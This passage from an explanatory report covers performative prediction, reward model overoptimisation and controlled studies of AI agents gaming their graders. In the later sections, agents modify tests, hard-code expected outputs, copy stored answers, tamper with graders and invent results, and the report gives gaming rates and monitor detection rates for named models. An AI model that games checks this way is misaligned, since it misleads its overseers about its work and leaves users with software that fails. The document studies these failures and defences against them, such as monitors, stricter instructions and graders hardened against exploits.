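The sensitivity ε is how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. The other two numbers describe the loss, the penalty for prediction errors that fitting tries to minimise. The curvature γ is the minimum sharpness with which the loss rises as the model moves away from the best fit, so when γ is high, a shift in the data moves the best fit less. The smoothness β is the maximum rate at which the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining therefore changes the model by at most εβ/γ times as much as the previous round did. If that ratio is 0.5, the changes at least halve each time and soon become negligible.

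If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates forever between predicting 1 and predicting 0. Each prediction is completely wrong, so a constant prediction of one half would do better. A traffic app would face a similar problem if drivers avoided any road it predicted would be jammed and crowded onto any road it predicted would be clear.

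The search engine can have the same problem. If m is 3 instead of 1, the refitted weights run 1, 0.10, 0.92, 0.12 and so on, and eventually alternate between about 0.87 and 0.13. The average squared error then alternates between about 5.2 and 0.76, which is much worse overall than the error of 1 from ignoring the data. The best fixed weight, one third, has an error of 0.56. Moving only halfway to the refitted weight each time would also work fairly well, since the weight would soon settle near 0.40, with an error of 0.60.

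Smaller updates don't always make the score converge, though. Perdomo and colleagues used about 18,000 real credit records to simulate a lender whose applicants could manipulate three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines. Full retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly, but failed to converge when they responded strongly. Taking one small step per round gave the same pattern, but more slowly.

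Many real rules also lack the smoothness that the theorem needs. A cut-off turns a tiny change in the rule into a sudden change in who qualifies, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a stable model may not exist in such cases. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that if applicants respond perfectly to a cut-off, even a small share of people who don't game can eliminate the stable points. Stable points exist again in their model of imperfect responses.

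Each round of retraining needs a fresh sample of how people respond to the current model, so a designer who retrains more often has less time to collect each sample. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining on large enough finite samples gets close to the stable model, but the sample size their proof requires grows very quickly with the number of features. With ten features and an outcome, halving the permitted distance from the stable model multiplies that size by about 2,000. Smaller samples may be enough in practice.

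### Which side updates faster

Perdomo and colleagues assume that people finish responding to each model before the designer retrains. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) instead assumes that people adapt gradually. The designer can then choose to be proactive, updating more slowly than people adapt, or reactive, updating faster.

Their running example is a spam filter. If a filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to work out which emails get past it, so the provider should anticipate those emails when choosing the filter. The provider leads and the spammers follow, as in ordinary strategic classification.

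Now suppose the provider retrains the filter every couple of hours, while spammers change their emails once a week. The spammers now lead and the provider follows, because the provider will retrain dozens of times before the spammers next change their emails. An email that beats the current filter is therefore little use to them. Their clicks for the week depend on the filter that results from their own emails, so their best emails are the ones that lead to the most favourable retrained filter.

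The faster side follows because it can finish responding to each move before the slower side moves again. The slower side learns to expect this response and plans for it. The main theorem in *Who Leads and Who Follows* is that if the decision-maker is proactive, play approaches the equilibrium in which the decision-maker leads, and if the decision-maker is reactive, play approaches the one in which the scored people lead.

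When one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, following is never worse than leading, because the follower sees the other side's move before choosing its own. The interests of a decision-maker and the people it scores usually conflict only in part, so either order could be better. Frankel and Kartik's case for commitment is compatible with this because it compares leading with refitting, which ends where each side has merely responded to the other's latest move. A designer who leads could choose that same rule, so leading can't be worse than refitting, but it can be worse than following.

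Zrnic and colleagues work through a linear prediction rule to show how both sides can gain. Take one feature with a variance of 1 that tracks the outcome one for one, apart from noise, and let everyone shift the feature by up to 2. The decision-maker predicts the outcome by multiplying the feature by a weight:

| | Decision-maker leads | Scored people lead |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the feature | 2 | 1 |
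| Weight on the feature | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Rise in people's predicted outcome | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Decision-maker's loss from gaming | 0.4 | 0.25 |

When people lead, they shift the feature by less than they could, because a shift of 2 would make the decision-maker cut the weight to 0.2, while a shift of 1 leaves it at 0.5 and raises their predictions by more. If people can't shift the feature by more than 1, the result is the same whichever side leads.

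The example depends on the rule having no constant term. Everyone shifts the feature by the same amount, so a decision-maker who could also subtract a constant would undo the gaming completely, whichever side led.

The second case is logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability that something belongs to a class, such as legitimate email. Only those outside the class, such as spammers, manipulate their features. Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side does worse when the decision-maker is reactive, for any original data, and that for some data both sides do strictly better. In simulations where gamers could shift their feature by up to 2, both sides gained from fast updating when 10 or 50 per cent of cases truly belonged to the class. When 90 per cent did, or when gamers could shift by only 1, fast and slow updating gave equal results. In this model, fast updating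 therefore helps both sides when gamers are numerous and can shift their feature far enough, but it doesn't stop the gaming.

Fast updating can also create opportunities for gaming. Ride-hailing platforms such as Uber raise fares automatically when few drivers are available. In *Hands on the Wheel* (2017), which Zrnic and colleagues cite, Mohlmann and Zalmanson found through interviews with drivers and posts on driver forums that some drivers would log off together, wait for the fare to surge and then log back on. The interviews and posts establish that drivers did this, but they can't show how common or profitable it was.

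The drivers lead in the theorem's sense, since they choose the action that triggers the best reaction from the platform. They exploit the speed of the pricing rule. If fares rose only after a shortage had lasted several hours, drivers would have to give up several hours of work to cause a surge. The result that both sides prefer fast updating concerns predictions of a true class that gaming doesn't change, so it doesn't cover this case, where drivers reduce the supply of cars by logging off.

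The theorem about who leads also needs several assumptions:

- People adapt on a fixed timescale, which the decision-maker can observe.
- One side is so much faster that it almost finishes adapting between the other side's updates.
- People learn from experience until, on average, they do about as well as the best single choice would have done.
- Each side always has a single best response, and small changes in behaviour cause only small changes in losses.
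- For a proactive decision-maker, the loss after people have responded is convex, meaning that it has no misleading local low points.

People who understand the game may not keep to a fixed timescale. If both sides would rather lead, each has a reason to update more slowly than the other, and Zrnic and colleagues say that this could prevent any interaction.

The model also treats the scored people as a single player with a common interest. One spammer among thousands barely affects the retrained filter, so that spammer gains nothing by holding back and may as well try to beat the current filter. The ride-hailing drivers had to coordinate before they could move the price. An AI model in training doesn't need to coordinate with others, because it can generate all the outputs that its grader sees. But it usually adapts much faster than the grader. Developers often update an AI model many times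 against a frozen reward model, which makes the developers proactive. Retraining the reward model now and then narrows the difference in speed, but the AI model still adapts faster.

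## Laboratory experiments on reward models: data volume, label accuracy and retraining

A developer who trains a language model against a reward model can see the score rise, but needs many new human judgements to know whether people prefer the new answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided collecting those judgements by using a large reward model in place of human judges. They treat the scores from this "gold" model as the truth.

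In this design, a language model writes two answers to each prompt, and the gold model labels the one it scores higher as preferred. A smaller reward model, the proxy, learns from these labels as it would from human ones. The researchers then optimise the language model against the proxy and track the gold score. They call it overoptimisation when the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Because the labels cost almost nothing, researchers can repeat the experiment with more labels, wrong labels or a retrained proxy. Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion. They generated 100,000 comparisons and kept a tenth for testing.

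### KL divergence as a measure of optimisation pressure

Most of these experiments measure optimisation pressure by how far the language model has moved from its starting point. For each answer that the optimised model gives, take the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms:

KL = average of log(new probability / original probability)

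Divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. An unchanged model has a divergence of 0. If a model now gives only answers that used to make up 1 per cent of its output, in the same relative proportions as before, its divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The usual formula for its divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

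The other common method is reinforcement learning, often with a penalty of λ for each nat. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) starts from the known solution for the best trade-off between proxy score and penalty, which multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(proxy score/λ) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

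For example, suppose that a model gives a good answer half the time, a dull one 49 per cent of the time and a polished but wrong one 1 per cent of the time. Their gold scores are 1, 0 and −1. The proxy agrees about the first two but gives the wrong answer a 4. Weakening the penalty then has this effect:

| Penalty λ | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy score | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
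| No optimisation | 0 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.48 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 3.62 | −0.77 |

At first the good answer gains the most probability and both scores rise. By the last row, the model gives the wrong answer 88 per cent of the time.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the change in gold score equals the covariance, across the original model's answers, between the gold score and the rescaled multipliers. A developer with some gold scores can therefore estimate the last column from a sample of the original model's answers, without training anything. The sample has to include the wrong answer, though, and a sample of twenty would miss it 82 per cent of the time.

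KL divergence works less well for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more of it than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise. In experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues on safety and summarisation, best-of-n came close to the highest score possible at each divergence, while three popular training algorithms scored well below that. A language model can change in ways that increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score, and a tiny but well-targeted change can alter its behaviour a lot.

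### The first fitted curves

Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and looked for simple curves that matched the gold score, with the starting score set to zero. They settled on two:

Best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of roughly 1,400 answers. In reinforcement learning, the decline is gentler because log d grows more slowly than d.

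The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The curves are still empirical, though, and the one for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Normal, independent error alone cannot explain the fall in the gold score, because under the regression formula for such error the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, since optimisation pushes answers outside the range on which the proxy was trained. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores held up better under optimisation. A larger language model did not overoptimise more, although they compared only two sizes.

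More comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but α and β did not follow a clean formula as the data grew. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Gao and colleagues suspected that these proxies had too few training steps, so they trained them on the same comparisons four times. The gold score did not change. A single pass over four times as many comparisons, which takes the same number of steps, did substantially better, so the proxies had lacked data rather than training steps.

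Larger proxies didn't cross the threshold much earlier than small ones. This finding contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal results, and Gao and colleagues warn that it may be an artefact of their setup.

### How much more comparisons help

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the missing law for data. They prove an upper bound on how far any method can raise the gold score:

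Gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, and M is the number of comparisons. In the model, a prompt makes a random share p of all possible answers relevant. The smaller of the two terms in the curly brackets sets the limit.

Both terms reflect how slowly the best of many normal draws improves as the number of draws grows. On average, the best of N draws lies no more than σ√(2 log N) above the mean. A budget of K nats allows about as much selection as taking the best of e^K answers, which gives σ√(2K). For the data term, M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers. The developer knows nothing about the other answers, so choosing among them yields only an average result. About 2pM of the compared answers will suit a new prompt, and the developer can't do better than pick the best of them.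 The extra 1 in the formula allows for prompts that none of the compared answers suit.

No other way of using the same comparisons can beat this bound, and wrong labels don't raise it. A developer can get fairly close to it by comparing every pair in a set of answers, which ranks them completely. For example, 4,950 comparisons cover every pair among 100 answers. Aouad and colleagues prove that a scheme of this kind comes within a factor of about √2 of the bound when M and K are large.

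The bound implies steeply diminishing returns. If we ignore constants, the attainable gain grows as √log M. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so it raises the attainable gain by a factor of only √2, or about 1.4. With the constants included, the factor is 1.8 if only one answer in a hundred suits a given prompt, because the first thousand comparisons then help very little.

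The same formula gives the best optimisation budget K, which grows as log(pM). A developer with ten times as much data can therefore allow another 2.3 nats, which in best-of-n sampling means choosing among about ten times as many answers. Going over this budget risks overoptimisation, while staying under it wastes some of the data.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The prompts came from a public collection of user questions on code, mathematics and other topics. Each training prompt supplied 300 comparisons, and the researchers increased the total number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, up to 1,000. They trained a proxy on each dataset, applied best-of-n sampling to 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest gold score reached at any n.

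They then compared four growth laws, using R², the share of the variation in the results that a curve explains. The table gives the fits for the smallest proxy, and its last column adds what each law would imply if it held without constants:

| Growth law | R², clean labels | R², noisy labels | Gain at 1,000,000 comparisons relative to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 | 0.951 | 1.4 times |
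| log M | 0.990 | 0.954 | 2 times |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 | 32 times |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 | 1,000 times |

The two fast-growing laws clearly fail. √log M and log M are much harder to tell apart because their curves have nearly the same shape over this range. With clean labels, √log M predicted significantly better than log M for both larger proxies, but not for the smallest. Replacing best-of-n with the reweighting by e^(proxy score/λ) gave a similar result.

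Each fitted curve also has a free starting level, so the fits test the shape of the growth but not the factor of 1.4. If the starting level is negative, the true factor is higher. The sweep varied the number of prompts and held comparisons per prompt at 300, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. It therefore measures the value of covering more topics, and 300 more comparisons on an old prompt may well be worth less than 300 on a new one. Results for models trained on 600 or more comparisons lie close to one smooth curve, which is another reason to doubt that 2,000 is a general threshold.

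The theory assumes that gold scores are normally distributed, but the experiment did not depend on that assumption. Aouad and colleagues inspected the distribution of gold scores for four prompts, and all four had a longer tail on the low side. They did not use human labels or train a language model by reinforcement learning.

### Random label errors and a mistaken judge

Human annotators agree only about 60 to 75 per cent of the time, so clean labels are unrealistic. In their noisy runs, Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random, with a probability that depended on the difference between the two gold scores, and 33.6 per cent of the 300,000 labels differed from the clean ones. The gain still grew roughly as √log M, though the fits were looser and log M fit marginally better for the smallest proxy. This noise is mild because most of the wrong labels fall on pairs that the gold model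 scores almost equally, where a mistake does little harm.

Label errors that occur regardless of how much two responses differ are more damaging, but reward models tolerate many of these too. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 0.843 on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, after training on clean labels. Replacing half the labels with arbitrary ones lowered accuracy to 0.757, still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Accuracy fell most on reasoning and difficult chat questions, and least on safety.

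More labels can make up for this kind of error, as a rough calculation shows. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, the average signal in each label is halved, so it takes about four times as many labels to average out the noise equally well. A set of 300,000 noisy comparisons is then about as informative as 75,000 clean ones. Under the √log M law, that lowers the attainable gain by only 6 per cent.

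*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that real annotators disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. More labels will help if annotators are guessing on those prompts, but not if most of them make the same mistake, such as preferring a confident answer to a correct one.

The gold-model design can't test the effect of such a shared mistake, because the gold model is correct by definition. If the gold model overrated long answers, the proxy would learn to overrate them too, and the researchers would record longer answers as an improvement. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and give the example of human labellers who choose answers that only appear to match what they want.

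These experiments therefore measure the gap between a reward model and its judge. Part of that gap can be systematic, since a small proxy may be unable to represent everything the gold model rewards. The gap between the judge and the goal, which caused the failures in Hanoi and CoastRunners, is zero in every run. The results on data volume are an upper limit in that they show what more data achieves when the judge is always right.

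### Retraining the reward model as the language model changes

The proxy makes its worst errors on answers unlike any in its training data, so an obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons on the language model's latest answers. Developers call this iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (iterated RLHF). In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran it for four rounds with a gold model of 7 billion parameters.

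In each round, the current language model (410 million parameters) wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. The gold model labelled the pairs, and a new proxy (70 million parameters) learned from the labels. The language model then trained against that proxy for 6,000 steps. Wolf and colleagues varied which comparisons the proxy learned from, how they combined old and new proxies, and where the language model started each round. They repeated most versions of the experiment eight times with different random choices.

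Retraining helped in every version that restarted the language model from its original state. After one round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but after four rounds it stayed positive past that point. This was true even when each proxy learned only from the newest 1,000 comparisons, which kept the data volume constant. The improvement in that version must come largely from comparisons on more relevant answers.

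Pooling the comparisons from all rounds did best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, a pooled proxy had been trained on 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. Wolf and colleagues also tried a sample of 1,000 drawn from all the rounds, which did only slightly better than the newest 1,000. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from the extra volume, and a smaller part from the variety of answers. Both 1,000 and 4,000 comparisons are few by the standards of the other experiments, and under the √log M law, extra volume should matter less for developers who already have hundreds of thousands.

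The gains levelled off after three rounds, and every version still showed some overoptimisation after four. Average scores understated the problem. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, the gap between them still grew at high KL divergence in every round, even where the averages were close.

Retraining the proxy also didn't repair a language model that had already learned to exploit an earlier proxy. When each round continued from the previous round's language model, the model overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold score did not exceed zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round from an equal blend of the previous and original models' parameters allowed a steady recovery on average but failed in the worst cases. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable, but it discards any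 useful behaviour learned in earlier rounds.

Diminishing returns are what Gao and colleagues had expected. They extended their reinforcement learning curve to k rounds that each cover an equal part of the total distance d:

Gold score = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Compared with a single round, k rounds add βd log k. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. The term in α doesn't change, so retraining should reduce the overoptimisation that comes from unfamiliar answers but not the loss from ordinary random error. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. The best version in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues restarted the language model each time instead of dividing up one long path, so their results agree with the formula's general shape but don't test it.

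Retraining the reward model can make the problem worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe a loop in which the language model moves towards answers that the reward model overrates, and those answers then dominate the data for the next reward model. If the reward model is too simple to represent the true preferences, fitting it to the new data can preserve the errors the language model exploits or introduce errors elsewhere. In a small simulation with a known goal, standard retraining first moved towards the best answer and then drifted away. This happened most often when the reward model had too little capacity, and increasing its capacity helped substantially.

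Ordinary training of the language model treats the current reward model as fixed. As a remedy, Gauthier and colleagues add a correction for how each answer would change the reward model at the next update. In the simplest practical version, the correction is the answer's latest score minus its score under the previous reward model. If retraining has just lowered an answer's score, the reward model had probably been overrating the answer, and the correction lowers the score further.

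The experiment tested this on a language model with 1 billion parameters, with a second model supplying the preferences and a third judging the results on 817 questions. Excluding ties, a version of the correction with access to the true preferences won 63 per cent of comparisons against standard retraining. The practical version won 55 per cent (242 against 201, with 374 ties), which is weak evidence for a modest gain. The experiment retrained only the last layer of the reward model, which made collapse more likely than usual.

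### Combining several reward models

A developer can also train several reward models and combine their scores, hoping that the models make different mistakes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five proxies on the same labels, which again came from a gold model, and varied only the random choices in training.

The method used to combine the proxies' scores can change which answer ranks higher. Suppose a bad answer gets 0 from four of the proxies and 10 from the fifth, while a decent answer gets 1 from all five. The bad answer has the higher average, 2 against 1. Taking the lowest score instead favours the decent answer, 1 against 0. A third method penalises disagreement by subtracting a multiple of the scores' variance from their average. If it subtracts half the variance, the bad answer falls to −6 and the decent one stays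 at 1.

Coste and colleagues tested the ensembles using best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers. The ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30 per cent over a single proxy when the labels were clean, and by about 75 per cent when the researchers deliberately made 25 per cent of them wrong. The two cautious methods showed no overoptimisation in either case, but simple averaging overoptimised when the labels were noisy. Four or five proxies were enough, and using an ensemble added to the gains from larger proxies or more data.

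Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The cautious methods reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single proxy reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, which used human preference labels for two of its three tasks. They trained 25 reward models for each task and size, from five separately pretrained language models. Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. But when two with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. Training a language model against one of the reward models increased the disagreement.

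An ensemble of reward models is useful because its members disagree. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in the final stage of training, and both did better than a single reward model. Some failures persisted because every member made the same error. Summaries became too short when the researchers optimised for factual accuracy and too wordy when they optimised for quality, and assistants overused formulaic answers.

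Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that optimising against a large enough ensemble of reward models does as well as optimising against the gold model if the members' errors are independent and average zero. They also show that if the members share an error, the ensemble converges to a reward that still contains it. Adding reward models therefore has the same limit as adding data. The choice of labels may explain part of the difference between the two experiments, because a gold model can't pass on human annotators' shared biases unless it has learned them.

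### Repairing known weak spots

Extra accuracy may be most valuable where a reward model is already known to fail. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a test made of 1,203 pairs of answers, each with one good answer and one with a specific flaw. The flaws follow 13 patterns, such as citing fake authority, leaving out a required step of reasoning or dropping necessary caveats. For the legal and policy questions, two attorneys drafted or revised the good answers, and a language model rewrote each one to add the flaw while keeping its length and structure. Law students then reviewed these pairs. The remaining pairs came from an existing test.

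Eight open reward models scored the good answer higher in 67.5 to 84.1 per cent of the held-out pairs on average, but accuracy was much lower on some kinds of pair. One model with 3 billion parameters scored the good answer higher in only 21 per cent of the pairs that tested for missing caveats, far worse than guessing. Larger models were not always more accurate, since one with 20 billion parameters had a lower average than one with 3 billion.

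Liu and colleagues' repair method, HARVE, needs no further training. A reward model of this kind converts each answer into a long list of numbers and multiplies them by a fixed list of weights to get the score. Liu and colleagues took pairs in which the reward model preferred the flawed answer and averaged the difference between the two answers' lists of numbers, which gave a direction that represents the flaw. They removed the part of the weights that points in that direction.

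Suppose there are only two numbers, with weights 3 and 2, and flawed answers differ from good ones only in having a higher second number. Removing that direction changes the weights to 3 and 0, so the flaw no longer raises the score. Liu and colleagues found that going beyond full removal worked better, and they chose strengths between 1.1 and 2.5 times full removal, depending on the reward model. At 1.25 times, the second weight in the example would become −0.5, and the flaw would lower the score.

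For each reward model, the researchers targeted the three or four professional patterns on which it did worst. They report that HARVE raised the share of correct preferences on these patterns by an average of 21.1 percentage points, although their figures for the individual models average about 24. They also report that HARVE's gain was 13.7 points larger than the gain from the better of two fine-tuning methods, which mixed the same kind of examples into ordinary preference data. A few well-chosen examples therefore helped more when the researchers used them to locate the error than when they added them to a larger dataset.

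On the patterns that Liu and colleagues did not target, the repair improved five of the eight reward models and made three worse, by at most 1.9 points. Seven of the eight also improved on a separate benchmark covering chat, code, mathematics and safety. But all of these tests use prewritten answers. Liu and colleagues did not train a language model against a repaired reward model, so nobody yet knows how quickly such training would expose a flaw outside the 13 patterns.

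## Controlled tests of AI agents on tasks with exploitable graders

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, for instance to run commands and edit files over many steps. Its grader is often a set of software tests on the same computer, so the agent can game it in more ways than by writing an answer that a reward model overrates. The agent may be able to change the tests, find a stored copy of the answer, or write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Several research groups have set tasks that allow such exploits and counted how often agents use them.

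### Telling gaming from honest work

Gamed and honest passes get the same score, so researchers need another way to tell them apart. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested agents on programming tasks from two public collections. They altered the tests to contradict the written instructions, for example by requiring the answer 3 where the instructions imply 2. They told the agents to prioritize the instructions over the tests, so any pass is gaming.

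GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, passed 76 per cent of the impossible tasks based on SWE-bench when one test was wrong and 54 per cent when two tests contradicted each other. SWE-bench consists of repairs to real software projects. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming puzzles, GPT-5 passed only 2.9 per cent of the tasks with one wrong test.

This design rarely mistakes honest work for gaming, but it only covers tasks where honest work can't pass. Hidden tests can also be used on ordinary tasks. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) sets 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agent can run visible tests, which check each feature separately. The hidden tests combine the same features, as a real user would, and add no new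 requirements. *SpecBench* measures gaming as the difference between the two pass rates.

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but scored much lower on the hidden tests when programs were large. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden test scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that hard-coded the test inputs. Giving agents more steps to improve their programs did not reliably shrink the gap, and in several settings the largest gaps grew.

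A shortage of tests may explain part of this pattern. The smaller tasks have about ten visible tests per thousand lines of code, and the largest have about one. But adding more tests of the same kind might not help much, because each test checks a single feature and many of the failures come from features that don't work together.

It is also doubtful that gaming explains the whole gap between visible and hidden test results. Code with ordinary programming errors can also pass visible tests and fail hidden ones, as Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Countdown-Code*. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, let them read and edit the visible tests, and held back up to ten tests per problem. On the 145 problems with clear instructions and correct tests, nine solutions passed the visible tests but failed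 a hidden one. Four of the nine were honest attempts, two had copied in expected answers, and three used shortcuts that don't solve the general problem. Three more shortcut solutions passed the hidden tests.

SpecBench's gap is therefore better read as how much visible tests overstate a program's quality, whatever the reason. This would also explain an apparent conflict between two studies. Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps for weaker models, whereas in ImpossibleBench the more capable models generally gamed more. A weak model that can't make the parts of a large program work together will show a large gap even if it doesn't game the tests.

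Another option is to have a language model read the agent's work. In EvilGenie, GPT-5 caught all the confirmed cases of gaming on clear problems and raised one false alarm, though there were only about a dozen cases. Longer work is harder to judge. The model-based monitors that Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86 to 89 per cent of gaming on the short puzzles, but only 42 to 65 per cent on the SWE-bench tasks.

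### Which models game when an honest solution exists

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that have an honest solution and an easier way to appear successful. The tasks fall into four families of six steps each, such as tracing a fault through server logs or making a program run faster. Agents do the steps singly or in chains, where each step needs the results of earlier ones. A grader outside the agent's reach recomputes the answers to check them. Separately, fixed rules search a log of the agent's actions for six kinds of exploit, including reading the grader's files, tampering with the grader and inventing the results of a skipped step.

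Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three doubtful flags and no missed cases. The rules detect only the kinds of exploit they describe, so the true rates may be higher.

Gaming rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent of runs for DeepSeek-R1-Zero (95 per cent confidence interval 10.0 to 18.5 per cent). DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training on text, gamed in only 0.6 per cent of runs (0.1 to 2.6 per cent). The difference between the two models was similar in all four task families. After that initial training, DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. Thaman treats the comparison as observational because all of this later training differs, so it can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

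Other pairs of models show the same pattern. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four open models with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. In every pair, the version with this training gamed more, with a relative increase of between 32 and 170 per cent. Five of the eight settings involve no programming, including one in which a customer-service agent can send its rating link more often to friendly customers than to angry ones. The gaming rate roughly quadrupled in the coding settings and rose by 43 per cent in the others. Some of this increase may reflect greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes did not get far enough in a task to game it.

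Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, which kept the same openings for exploits but raised the typical honest solution from 12 tool calls to 23. The exploit rate rose in all 13 models. OpenAI's o3 went from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from zero to 1.8 per cent, an increase too small to be conclusive for a single model. The rate also jumped in chains of five steps, where the fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see. Thaman thinks agents take more shortcuts once they can no longer check their own work. If so, hidden checks may stop gaming from succeeding without stopping agents from trying it.

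### Telling agents not to game

Telling an agent not to game its tests can reduce gaming, but the effect depends on the wording and the model. Zhong and colleagues compared four versions of the instructions on the short puzzles with contradictory tests, and all four told the agent not to modify the tests. With the two loosest versions, GPT-5 and o3 still gamed more than 85 per cent of the time, since there are other ways to pass. The strictest version also told them to stop and explain the fault if a test was faulty, rather than bend the code to fit it. With that version, GPT-5's rate fell to 1 per cent, but o3's fell only to 33 per cent.

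Strict wording had much less effect on the longer SWE-bench tasks, where it lowered GPT-5's rate from 66 to 54 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50 per cent. Letting agents end the task by flagging it for a human worked better for OpenAI's models. GPT-5's rate dropped from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues named the exact exploit they were measuring and told models to avoid it. This lowered the rate of gaming for every model except one that already gamed rarely. Models almost stopped recording invalid sales to meet a quota, but the instruction had less effect on coding tasks. The researchers expect weaker results in practice because a developer won't know every exploit in advance. The instruction also doesn't change the grader, so a gamed answer still passes.

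These results come mostly from models released in 2025, and later models have behaved very differently from one release to the next. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined recorded passes on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder collection of software repairs. They confirmed gaming on 24 per cent of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 passed and 73 per cent of those that Claude Fable 5 passed, but only 11 per cent for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, the rate was 68 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-6 Astra. The runs differed in settings and network access, so differences between the models may not explain all of the variation.

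### Hardening the task and its grader

Hardening means changing a task or its grader to close known ways of gaming it. Thaman tried four measures separately and then together:

| Measure | Exploit rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No hardening | 6.5 |
| Random changes to intermediate files | 5.2 |
| Checks that each step really happened | 4.4 |
| Less access to files around the task | 4.1 |
| Protected grader with strict rules for reading answers | 3.8 |
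| All four | 0.8 |

Each measure alone removed less than half of the gaming. If their effects had been independent, 1.3 per cent would have remained. The combination left slightly less than that.

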